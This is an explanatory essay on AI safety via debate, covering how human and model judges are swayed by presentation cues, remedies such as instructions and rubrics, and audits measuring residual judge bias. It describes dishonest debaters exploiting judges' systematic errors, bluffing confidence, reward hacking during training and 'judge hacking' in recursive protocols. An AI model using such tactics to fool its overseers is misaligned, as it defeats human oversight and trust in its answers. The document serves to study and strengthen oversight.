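# Instructing and Training Judges to Discount Rhetoric and Presentation

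## How debate judging works and where presentation enters

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Proponents hope that a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone can still tell which argument holds up better under criticism. But besides soundness, arguments differ in length, confidence, formatting and number of references. These are presentation cues, features of how an argument is put that can vary while its content stays the same. Discounting a cue means giving it only the weight it deserves as evidence, which may be none.

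### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a basic game in which two agents see a question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads everything and names a winner, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first agent has no further reply, Bali wins. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, rather than every consideration about beaches and temperatures. This keeps a debate short enough for a person to follow.

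Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues support this claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. They consider a judge limited to calculations that stay practical as problems grow. If the judge can only check an answer supplied by one system, it can settle the problems in a class called NP. If it presides over a perfectly played debate, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is far larger. The judge in this proof is an algorithm that checks one final step and never makes a mistake, so presentation cannot sway it. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to find out whether people come close enough to that ideal.

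In the original game, the agents choose their own answers and may agree. Many later experiments assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so that the experimenters can score the judge's verdict. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train the model to earn high ratings. If the raters can't tell true answers from ones that only sound true, the training teaches the model to sound true. In the paper's experiments, human experts argued about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read, and the experts could quote short passages. Judges picked the correct answer 84% of the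 time after debates and 74% after consultancies, in which the consultant had an even chance of defending the wrong answer. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to the everyday situation of deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

Both protocols deliberately put the judge at a disadvantage, since a judge who already knew the answer would not need debaters. Experimenters do this either by hiding information, as with the unread stories, or by choosing a less capable judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) took the second approach. Its judges saw the whole problem and the whole proposed solution, but were weaker models than the ones they judged. In either case, a judge who can check only part of an argument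 has to decide about the rest on other grounds, and delivery is one of the few things the judge can always observe.

### The verdict as answer and as reward

A verdict answers the question under debate, and developers can also use it to train the debaters. Irving and colleagues proposed training by self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, in which a system plays against copies of itself and every win strengthens the moves that led to it. In debate, the judge decides what counts as a win. Because they expected human time to run short, they also suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. More recent work has used models as judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model offers a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a model judge delivers the verdict (RLAIF is reinforcement learning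 from AI feedback, and reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task).

A consistent bias in a judge's verdicts does more damage than a single wrong verdict, because training pushes the debaters towards whatever the judge favours. A small experiment by Irving and colleagues illustrates the problem. Two agents argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels that the agents chose to reveal. The judge was right on 59.4% of images when the pixels were random and on 88.9% after debates in which both sides had to commit to a digit at the start. With random pixels, its mistakes were scattered across the digits, but in the debates the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. The agents had searched through thousands of possible continuations and found that this judge would readily mistake a 5 for an 8 or a 4 for a 9. A judge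 of written arguments that favoured confident prose would have the same kind of weakness.

The two kinds of judging error also have different effects in training. Accepting a wrong solution rewards the model for flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. A judge who rejects everything gives the debaters nothing to learn from, though this difference may make a suspicious judge look attractive. Elasky and colleagues had their judges mark a single proposed solution as correct or incorrect after a critic had agreed or disagreed with it. In the three of their five model pairings where debate helped, it cut the rate of wrongly accepted solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy and barely changed the rate of wrongful rejections.

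### Kinds of judge

Human judges read the transcript and choose, sometimes attaching a probability to the choice. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of model judge by their output. A generative judge writes out a judgment and a verdict. A discriminative judge, also called a reward model, is trained to output a number for each response, with no written reasoning. Developers can address a generative judge's bias by giving it written instructions or a form to fill in, but they can do little about a discriminative judge's bias except change its training.

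Judges of any kind can work by pairwise choice, picking the better of two arguments, or by separate scoring, marking each argument on its own. General scepticism, meaning lower belief in all arguments alike, affects the two methods differently. If a judge takes ten points off every argument, the pairwise choices stay the same, but in separate scoring some arguments drop below the threshold for acceptance. This can make a sceptical judge look skilled. If 80 of 100 proposed solutions are wrong, a judge who rejects all 100 is right 80% of the time without distinguishing good solutions from bad ones. Elasky and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting macro-F1, which scores the judge's handling of correct and incorrect solutions separately and then averages the two scores. The judge who rejects everything gets 0.89 on the incorrect solutions and 0 on the correct ones, an average of about 0.44.

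### A plain argument and a polished one

A small invented case makes the problem concrete. A shop raises the price of a coat by 20 per cent, and a month later cuts the new price by 20 per cent. Is the coat back at its original price? The plain argument is correct:

> No. A coat at 100 goes up to 120. A fifth of 120 is 24, so the cut brings it down to 96.

The polished argument is wrong:

> Yes, without any doubt. The first change adds 20 per cent and the second removes 20 per cent, so they cancel and the net change is exactly zero. This is the well-known principle of percentage symmetry (Hartwell, *Foundations of Retail Arithmetic*, ch. 3).

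Hartwell, the book and the principle are all made up. The polished argument is longer, more confident and better laid out, and it includes a citation, but none of this is relevant to the price of the coat. Unlike most readers of this example, judges in real debates often can't check the answer themselves.

Zhou and colleagues put the distinction between content and presentation into symbols. A judge $J$ receives an instruction $I$, a set of responses $R_i$ and some surrounding context $C$. Ideally its verdict depends only on $Q(I,R_i)$, how well each response does the task:

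$$J(I,\{R_i\},C)=f(\{Q(I,R_i)\})$$

In practice the verdict can also depend on features $Z_i$ that are irrelevant to the task, such as tone, length and formatting, and on the context:

$$J(I,\{R_i\},C)=f(\{Q(I,R_i)\},\{Z_i\},C)$$

A judge is biased when a change in $Z_i$ or $C$ systematically changes the verdict while every $Q$ stays fixed. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this from judgment error, where the judge misestimates $Q$ through lack of knowledge or reasoning ability. A judge who believes that equal percentages cancel will answer "yes" about the coat no matter how the two arguments look, which is a judgment error. A judge who would answer "no" if both arguments were plain, but switches to "yes" because of the heading and the citation, is biased. Getting judges to discount presentation can help the second judge, but the first needs to learn how percentages work.

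### Are judges good enough?

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that judges would show belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. They listed things to try if people turned out to be too weak as judges: a majority vote of several judges, more weight for those who judge well, different instructions, and teaching or practice. Irving and Askell (2019) developed that list into a research programme in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that debate removes biases and adds reasoning power when the judge is strong, but magnifies a weak judge's weaknesses because debaters learn to exploit them. Their intuition was that debate works only above some threshold of judge ability, and they said nobody knew whether people are above it.

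They asked, among other things, whether good judges can be told from bad ones, whether skill in judging carries over from one subject to another, whether training improves it, and whether teams do better than individuals. They hoped to find or train "superjudges" as had been done in forecasting, where some amateurs consistently outdo professionals and short training has had lasting effects. They proposed experiments with people in all the roles because language models of the time could not hold a real debate. In one of their informal trials, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge sided with the lying expert because he or she had misunderstood the question, which the honest expert never noticed. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, this was an error rather than a bias, and a warning about slick presentation would not have prevented it.

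In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models in every role. They ran debates and consultancies on nine kinds of task, with Gemini Pro 1.5 arguing and models of equal or lower ability judging. Newer systems have long since overtaken these models, but the results for open consultancy are still useful. In this variant, the consultant argues for whichever answer it would itself give, and the judges were about equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. On tasks where only the consultant could read the source text, open consultancy was still more accurate than the corresponding form of debate, because the consultant was right 88% of the time. With an opponent present, judges caught wrong answers much more often but also rejected somewhat more right ones.

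Kenton and colleagues also tried two simple ways of improving the judge. Showing it up to six worked examples did not help significantly. Asking it to reason step by step before answering either made no difference or made it worse. They thought this might have been because a weak judge's own reasoning displaced better reasoning in the transcript. They suspected that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than judge debates, and suggested fine-tuning models for judging.

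Later evidence is similarly mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), lay people answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments before and after reading a debate or a consultancy. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not rise after a consultancy. Among model judges tested without a planted prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that did not reach conventional statistical significance. Elasky and colleagues examined how their judges used the transcript. When debate helped, the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. When it failed, the judge summarised the objection as if it were testimony and checked the solution much less often than it had without a critic. A judge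 that does this has little to go on except presentation and its own prior leanings.

### Remedies on the judge's side

Five kinds of remedy change who reads the debate or how they read it, and leave the debaters' words alone. An instruction names a cue that should not sway the judge, such as headings and references when deciding about the coat. A rubric is a scoring form that replaces a single overall verdict with separate marks for stated criteria, such as whether the sums are right. In practice with feedback, the judge decides a series of cases and learns the true answer after each. Fine-tuning trains a model judge further on examples chosen to break its reliance on a cue. A panel combines several judges by vote or discussion. Other remedies rewrite the transcript to remove the cue or adjust the scores afterwards, for instance to cancel a known preference for length.

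The goal of such a remedy is better discrimination, the ability to tell correct arguments from incorrect ones. The remedy may instead make judges suspicious of arguments in general, or of anything that looks polished. The coat example can't separate these outcomes, because a judge who has merely learned to distrust headings and citations will answer "no" and be right. If the styles are swapped, so that "no" comes with the heading, numbered steps and a citation and "yes" comes in one bare sentence, the same judge will be wrong. A crossed test uses both versions, with the cue on the correct side in some items and on the incorrect side in others.

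In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. In some debates, rhetoric was added to the side accusing the true culprit, and in others to the side accusing an innocent suspect. The rhetoric drew verdicts towards whichever side used it, by 8.6 percentage points on average. The 88 participants who could say afterwards which side had used it had chosen that side 48% of the time, against 63% for the others. They may have successfully discounted the rhetoric, but this would not in itself have made them right more often, because the truthful side used it as often as the false one. The same doubt applies to the checklists and scoring rubrics that Liu and colleagues recommend trying on debate judges, which might help judges weigh the evidence better or might only make them harder to convince.

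## Theory: what discounting a cue requires

### A confident tone as evidence

A judge who can't check an argument may still learn something from how confidently the debater puts it. Suppose that debaters sound confident 60% of the time when their answer is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Dividing 60 by 40 gives 1.5, the likelihood ratio of a confident tone. Bayes' rule gives the effect that hearing it should have on the judge's odds:

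$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{confident})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{confident})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{confident}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{confident}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

A judge who starts at even odds should move to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If the content of the argument has already brought the judge to 2 to 1, the tone should raise the odds to 3 to 1, which increases the probability from 67% to 75%.

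If the two debaters' tones vary independently, only the right side sounds confident in 36% of debates (0.6 × 0.6) and only the wrong side in 16% (0.4 × 0.4). In the remaining 48% the tones match. A judge with no other evidence could side with the more confident debater, toss a coin when the tones match, and be right 60% of the time. Telling this judge to ignore tone would lower accuracy by ten percentage points.

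The likelihood ratio depends on how the debaters behave, which training can change. If confidence wins verdicts and developers reward wins, both debaters will learn to sound confident whether they are right or wrong. Once they sound confident 95% of the time in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the judge should ignore the tone. The ratio can also drop below 1 if debaters bluster more when they have a bad case. If they sound confident 90% of the time when wrong and 75% when right, the ratio is 0.83, and the judge should treat a confident tone as weak evidence against the speaker.

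Even a debater's honest estimate of its chances can be useless to the judge if the other side gives the same estimate. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) considers debates between two copies of the same model. Because each debate has one winner, each copy's chance of winning must be 50%, and the paper concludes that the models are overconfident.

Debate rules can help confidence keep some value as evidence. Irving and colleagues suggested that the rules could require debaters to state how confident they are in each point, and let an opponent attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. This would make bluffing risky. They added that such debates would need testing, because people often find probabilistic arguments difficult to judge.

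### Correcting for an unwanted influence

Knowing that a cue deserves no weight doesn't stop it from having an effect. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke (1994) used the term mental contamination for unwanted judgments that people reach through mental processes they are unaware of or can't control. An interviewer who thinks badly of a job candidate may wonder whether the candidate's race affected her opinion, but she can't tell by examining the opinion. Similarly, a judge who finds the polished argument about the coat convincing can't tell by examining that opinion whether the argument's invented reference contributed to it.

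Wilson and Brekke argued that to remove an unwanted influence, people must be aware of it, want to correct for it, know which way and how far it pushes their judgment, and be able to make the adjustment. A bias-aware instruction, which names a cue and tells the judge not to be swayed by it, can easily provide the awareness and perhaps some of the motivation. It usually gives the direction too, as in "don't be impressed by citations", but rarely the size, which the instruction's writer may not know. Even a judge who knows the size may be unable to stop an argument from feeling convincing.

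To discount a cue by the right amount, a debate judge needs to know how much the cue currently moves the verdict and how much it should. Introspection is a poor guide to the first. The second depends on the cue's likelihood ratio, which changes as the debaters train.

In Duane Wegener and Richard Petty's flexible correction model (1997), people who lack this knowledge correct according to their own theory of the bias, so two people with opposite theories will adjust the same judgment in opposite directions. The model also implies that trying harder to be accurate is often not enough, because someone can think carefully about a question without noticing that anything has biased their answer. Paying debate judges for correct verdicts may therefore make them read more closely but still leave them vulnerable to the influence of presentation.

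Suppose polish adds 10 points to a judge's rating of an argument on a 100-point scale. If the judge believes it adds 4 points and so takes off 4, the argument keeps 6 points of unearned credit. This is undercorrection. If the judge believes it adds 18 points and so takes off 18, the polished argument ends up 8 points below a plain one with the same content. This is overcorrection. People can even overcorrect for a bias they never had. If polish has no effect on a judge, but the judge believes it adds 10 points and takes off 10, the correction creates a 10-point bias against polished arguments.

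In early studies of warnings, awareness of an influence sometimes eliminated it, sometimes led people to adjust too little and sometimes too much, according to a survey by Wilson and Brekke quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010). Twenty years after that survey, Chien, Wegener and colleagues (2014), in *The Flexible Correction Model*, still thought that psychologists had paid less attention to how people react to their biases than to the biases themselves.

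People can overcorrect even when they know exactly what information to disregard. In an experiment in *Overcorrection*, participants compared two job candidates. Both had two positive letters of recommendation, but the second also had a negative letter that later turned out to be irrelevant. Without that letter the two files were equivalent, yet participants rated the second candidate higher. They had apparently added back more than the negative letter had taken away. If debate judges also overcorrect for positive information, a debater whose impressive credential turns out to be irrelevant could be rated lower than one who never mentioned a credential.

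Courts rely on this kind of correction whenever a judge tells jurors to disregard something they have heard. *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments* (Wegener, Kerr and colleagues, 2000) applies the model to jury instructions. In this account, jurors who try to remove an influence they consider illegitimate rely on their own theories of how it affected them. Two jurors who hear the same instruction may therefore adjust by different amounts or in different directions.

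### Better judgment or a higher bar

A warning can also change how readily a judge believes arguments in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates this willingness to believe from the ability to tell correct arguments from incorrect ones. *Can we trust the judge* proposes using this theory to model human judges in debate experiments.

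The theory assumes that each argument gives the judge an impression of strength. Right arguments give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, and the judge accepts every argument whose impression exceeds some threshold. In the standard version, the impressions in each group follow a normal curve with the same spread. Discrimination is then the distance between the two averages, measured in units of that spread:

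$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of right arguments the judge accepts, $F$ is the share of wrong arguments the judge accepts, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A $d'$ of 0 means the judge can't tell right arguments from wrong ones at all.

Take a judge who accepts 80% of right arguments and 40% of wrong ones. After a warning about rhetoric, the same judge accepts 65% of right arguments and 25% of wrong ones. Anyone who looked only at the wrong arguments would conclude that the warning had worked well. The calculation gives a different answer:

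$$d'_{\text{before}}=z(0.80)-z(0.40)=0.842-(-0.253)\approx1.09$$

$$d'_{\text{after}}=z(0.65)-z(0.25)=0.385-(-0.674)\approx1.06$$

The judge's ability to tell good arguments from bad has hardly changed, but the threshold for accepting an argument has risen, so the judge now rejects more of both. Some experiments with mock jurors have found this general scepticism.

Plain accuracy can be misleading here, as it can with the judge who rejects every solution. The first two rows of the table below show the judge before and after the warning. The last row shows a judge who has really improved, rejecting more wrong arguments without rejecting more right ones.

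| Judge | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | $d'$ | Accuracy if 20% of arguments are right | Accuracy if 50% are right | Accuracy if 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | 64% | 70% | 76% |
| After the warning | 65% | 25% | 1.06 | 73% | 70% | 67% |
| Improved | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | 76% | 77.5% | 79% |

For the same judge, an experiment that tested the warning mostly on wrong arguments would show a gain of nine points, and one that tested it mostly on right arguments would show a loss of nine. A study that reports only how often people rejected wrong arguments can't distinguish the warned judge from the improved one, since both accept 25% of them.

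If a judge's impressions of right and wrong arguments have unequal spreads, moving the threshold can change $d'$ slightly even though the impressions stay the same. A difference as small as 0.03 would mean little in any case.

### What cancels when the judge must choose

General scepticism doesn't change pairwise verdicts, but distrust of a single cue does. If the impressions of the two arguments are independent, the theory predicts that the judge in the example will pick the right argument 78% of the time before the warning and 77% after it.

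A little algebra shows the difference. Let $q$ be the strength of an argument's content as the judge perceives it. Let $c$ be 1 if the argument uses the cue and 0 if it doesn't, let $w$ be the weight the judge gives the cue, and let $k$ be the amount by which a sceptical judge marks every argument down. The difference between the scores of arguments A and B is:

$$(q_A+wc_A-k)-(q_B+wc_B-k)=(q_A-q_B)+w(c_A-c_B)$$

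The scepticism $k$ has disappeared, but the cue remains whenever only one side uses it. Suppose the right argument has a content score of 6, the wrong one has 5, and the judge adds 2 points for polish. If only the wrong argument is polished, it wins 7 to 6. Setting $w$ to 0 lets the right argument win 6 to 5.

An overcorrecting judge might subtract 2 points for polish where the biased judge added 2. This judge also gets the example right, by 6 to 3. But if the right argument is the polished one, that argument loses by 5 to 4. A crossed test would reveal this error.

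In consultancy, the judge has only one case to accept or reject, so general scepticism can change the verdict. A warning that only made judges harder to convince could therefore change many verdicts in consultancy but almost none in debate. Scepticism could also change the results of studies in which people rate one message at a time, so those results need the same caution.

When both sides use a cue equally often, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, even a perfect correction may not raise average accuracy. For example, a judge might pick the right side in 77% of debates when that side is polished and in 63% when the other side is, for an overall accuracy of 70%. A correction that produced 70% in both halves would eliminate the 14-point effect of presentation but leave overall accuracy unchanged. It would help once liars used the cue more than honest debaters, because the uncorrected judge's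 accuracy would then drop towards 63%.

The bias also cancels without any correction by the judge if both sides use the cue equally, because $c_A-c_B$ in the equation is then zero. Honest debaters can match dishonest ones on some cues, such as numbered steps and clear writing, but not on all of them. A debater who invents references can always add another, and a debater who is honest about uncertainty can't sound as certain as an opponent who is willing to bluff.

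### When the judge's errors are systematic

Irving and colleagues hoped that at equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. They wanted "convincing" to mean revealing subtle arguments rather than misleading salesmanship. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might instead find a "bug" in the human judge, as a hacker finds one in software. It left open whether debate would fail gracefully as the judge departed from the ideal.

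Formal work since then has strengthened the case for honesty, assuming the judge is sound. In an earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, every dishonest strategy had a winning reply, but finding it could be complicated. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice for a debater whatever the opponent does. This guarantee holds for each question. If a claim is false, the opponent can efficiently find a flawed sub-claim to put before the human judge.

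*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that earlier formal analyses treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct, so by assumption the judge cannot get a sub-claim wrong. If a person accepts a false sub-claim because of an impressive reference, the sub-claim counts as true in these analyses, and defending it counts as honest.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) address this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. Judge hacking means exploiting the judge's biases to win. In a recursive protocol, a debater breaks a claim into sub-claims and the opponent challenges one. They repeat this until the disputed piece is small enough for the judge to check. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper's main conclusion is that systematic errors by the judge could allow dishonest debaters to win.

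The coat example shows how this can happen. The claim that the coat is back at its original price depends on two sub-claims: that the increase added 20 per cent of the old price, and that the cut took off the same amount. The second is false, and an honest opponent will challenge it. But a judge who believes that equal percentages cancel will still accept it, so the liar wins even though the opponent found the flaw. The liar also wins if the judge would have rejected the sub-claim on its own but accepts it when the liar mentions Hartwell's book. The opponent can object that the book is irrelevant, but in Wilson and Brekke's terms, this only makes the judge aware of the bias and its direction, and the judge still has to work out how much to adjust.

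Debaters can steer towards a judge's consistent errors, as they did in the digit experiment. If a judge gets 1% of sub-claims wrong through random slips, a liar gets past the judge about once in a hundred attempts, and asking again will usually reveal the mistake. If the judge always fails on the same 1%, the liar only has to find one of them. Suppose a liar can build the false case in 200 ways, each of which depends on a different sub-claim with an independent 1% chance of being one the judge gets wrong. The chance that at least one of them will work is $1-0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. A judge who is sensitive to presentation gives the liar more options, because the liar can word each sub-claim in many ways.

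An average accuracy of 99% would therefore give little reassurance. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial that a judge be reliable in the worst case, across all the claims a dishonest debater can reach. They also argue that diverse juries could reduce the risk. Adding an opponent also helps to some extent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that it made a model judge harder to fool during training.

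*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that most earlier work studied debate as a game with a known judge and neglected its use for training a model on the judge's verdicts. The paper proves that when the judge can be wrong, a small number of errors in judgment can lead to a large error in learning. Developers therefore can't assume that the damage to training will be proportional to the judge's error rate, though the result doesn't show that every biased judge will ruin training.

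Theorists can respond by building human error into the guarantee. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets two limits for each round of questioning, one on how often a check passes a false claim and one on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Anyone using the guarantee has to supply both numbers. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looked for ways to make debate tolerate human errors, and a commenter, Wei Dai, asked how to choose ε, the error rate in the analysis. Presentation makes ε harder to choose because the error rate depends on how the debater writes as well as on the judge. If a debater picks, from thousands of versions, prose that this judge tends to believe, an error rate measured on ordinary prose could be much too low.

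## Measuring how much presentation still moves a judge

A developer who warns a judge about impressive citations, or trains it to ignore them, needs to know how much they still affect its verdicts. This remaining influence is the judge's residual sensitivity. Researchers usually measure it by counterfactual perturbation. They rewrite an argument to change one presentation cue while keeping the content the same, then check whether the verdict changes. Running the same test before and after the warning or training gives an estimate of how much it changed the judge's sensitivity to that cue.

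### A perturbation audit step by step

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark for such tests, JudgeBiasBench, from a large collection of paired answers to users' requests. Human annotators had already marked the better answer in each pair. It covers twelve possible influences on a judge. Seven concern wording or layout: length, citations, attractive formatting, assertive phrasing, flattery of the user, emotional tone and concrete-looking detail. The other five are the order of the answers, a claim that most people prefer one of them, a "wait, let me think" remark inserted between them, and mentions of the writer's gender or race.

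Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs for each influence. Except in the length test, they left out pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one, because a preference for length could otherwise be mistaken for a preference for something else.

For the seven wording and layout cues, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote both answers. It weakened or removed the cue in the better answer and added it to the worse one, under instructions to change as little else as possible. For example, if the correct argument about the coat had included a reference, the model would have deleted the reference and added one to the incorrect argument.

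A rewrite meant to change only an answer's presentation can also change its quality. In one pair, the user had written "I want to argue with you", and the better answer cheerfully invited the user to pick a topic. The worse answer, rewritten to look attractive, became a well-organised guide to productive argument and was now the more useful of the two. To catch such cases, Zhou and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge the rewritten pairs again and kept only those on which it agreed with the original human label. This left 2,380 of the 3,500 pairs rewritten for the seven cues. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that 95 contained the intended cue and 97 kept the original order of quality.

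This filter may remove some of the pairs on which a cue is most persuasive. If an added citation fools Gemini 2.5 Pro, the pair looks as if its true order had changed, so the filter drops it. Judges that resemble Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore look less biased than they are.

Finally, each judge gives a verdict on the original pair and another on the rewritten pair. The bias sensitivity rate (BSR) is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong:

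$$\mathrm{BSR}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{I}(\hat y_i^{\text{orig}}=y_i \,\wedge\, \hat y_i^{\text{bias}}\neq y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbb{I}(\hat y_i^{\text{orig}}=y_i)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the human label for pair $i$, $\hat y_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $\hat y_i^{\text{bias}}$ are the judge's verdicts before and after the rewrite, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 original pairs. After the rewrite, it gets 12 of those 80 wrong and 5 of the other 20 right. Its BSR is 12/80, or 15%. The 5 corrected verdicts don't enter the BSR, but they do affect accuracy, which falls from 80% to 73%. Zhou and colleagues count only originally correct verdicts to separate bias from judgment error, since an error on a pair the judge already had wrong can't be attributed to the cue.

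### Eighteen judges

Zhou and colleagues audited eleven generative judges and seven discriminative ones. The table shows five of these eighteen judges. The last column is calculated from the two columns of changed verdicts and the number of pairs, which was 4,504 for generative judges and 3,004 for reward models.

| Judge | Accuracy on original pairs | BSR | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
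|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | −2.1 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | −21.5 points |
| Prometheus-7B | 66.1% | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 | −20.0 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | −1.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 83.1% | 23.3% | 588 | 161 | −14.2 points |

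Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate of the eighteen, and Prometheus-7B, a small model fine-tuned for judging, had the highest. The two reward models were equally accurate on the original pairs, but one had twice the BSR of the other, a difference that comparing them on ordinary accuracy would not have revealed.

An overall rate also averages over different cues, some of which have little to do with how a debater writes. Attractive formatting reversed 22.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, while invented citations reversed only 3.1%. Assertive phrasing reversed 5.9% of Claude's correct verdicts and 68.4% of Prometheus's. A developer worried about bluffing debaters would learn more from the rates for assertive phrasing than from the overall rates.

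The wrong-to-right column shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 291 of its 727 original mistakes on the altered pairs, even though those pairs should have been harder. The Skywork model's changes in the two directions were nearly balanced, and a standard statistical test did not reject equal rates at the usual threshold (p = 0.056). Its BSR of 11.4% is therefore good evidence that rewriting an answer can change the model's verdict, but weak evidence that the verdict moves towards the cue. The other reward model's verdicts changed much more often in one direction than the other (588 against 161), so the two models differ more than the twofold gap in their rates suggests.

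A cue can also shift a judge's scores without changing any verdict. The second reward model scored the better answer 1.44 points above the worse one on average before the rewrites and 0.92 points above it afterwards. When developers use such scores as rewards in training, the narrower margin weakens the incentive to give the better answer, even in pairs where it still scores higher.

In this audit, a judgment was "correct" if it matched human annotators' choice of the better answer, and the annotators may themselves prefer tidy formatting. The answers also had no opponent who could point out that a citation was invented. The rates therefore don't carry over directly to debates about questions with true answers.

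### Robustness without an answer key

These models are old by now. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is older still. The most recent audit, of judges from the autumn of 2026, uses a method that Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, published under the name CALM, short for Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases. Its main measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same when the cue is added:

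$$\mathrm{RR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{I}(\hat y_i^{\text{bias}}=\hat y_i^{\text{orig}})$$

The formula for the robustness rate doesn't include the correct label $y_i$, so researchers can apply it to questions with no known correct answer. But a verdict that changes from wrong to right lowers the rate as much as one that changes from right to wrong. A judge that always picks the first answer would have a perfect robustness rate for citations and a BSR of zero, so neither measure is very useful without the judge's accuracy.

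Ye and colleagues tested six judges in 2024 and found that an invented citation left 66% of ChatGPT's verdicts unchanged, 85% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 87% of Claude 3.5's. More capable models were not always steadier. When a rewrite gave one answer an emotional tone, ChatGPT kept 80% of its verdicts but GPT-4 Turbo kept only 65%.

Some of these verdicts would have changed without the added cue. Ye and colleagues also sent each judge the same prompt twice with no cue, and called the share of matching verdicts the consistency rate. GPT-4 Turbo's consistency rate was 85.6% on the dataset that the citation test drew from, so repeating the prompt changed 14.4% of its verdicts. Adding a citation changed 15.4%, so this inconsistency alone could explain almost all of the apparent effect. For ChatGPT, adding a citation changed 33.8% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changed 9.4%, which leaves a large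 effect.

Ye and colleagues ran their judges at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that adds some randomness to a model's output. Lowering the temperature to zero reduces this randomness but doesn't eliminate it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) gave four Gemini and Claude judges identical prompts ten times each at temperature zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and benchmark. The flips were concentrated in close calls. On items where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict ever changed, it flipped about 40% of the time. Ayyagari tentatively attributes the instability in general to how cloud services batch and route requests, and recommends at least five runs per judge.

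Noise distorts a flip rate more than an average. In Ayyagari's tests, random changes in Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts largely cancelled out, and none of the ten models it was ranking switched between beating the baseline and losing to it from one run to another. A flip rate counts changes in either direction, so they can't cancel out. A judge that is unaffected by citations but randomly reverses 5% of its correct verdicts would have a BSR of about 5%.

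Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for this by subtracting the changes that repetition alone produces:

$$E=(1-\mathrm{RR})-(1-\mathrm{CR})=\mathrm{CR}-\mathrm{RR}$$

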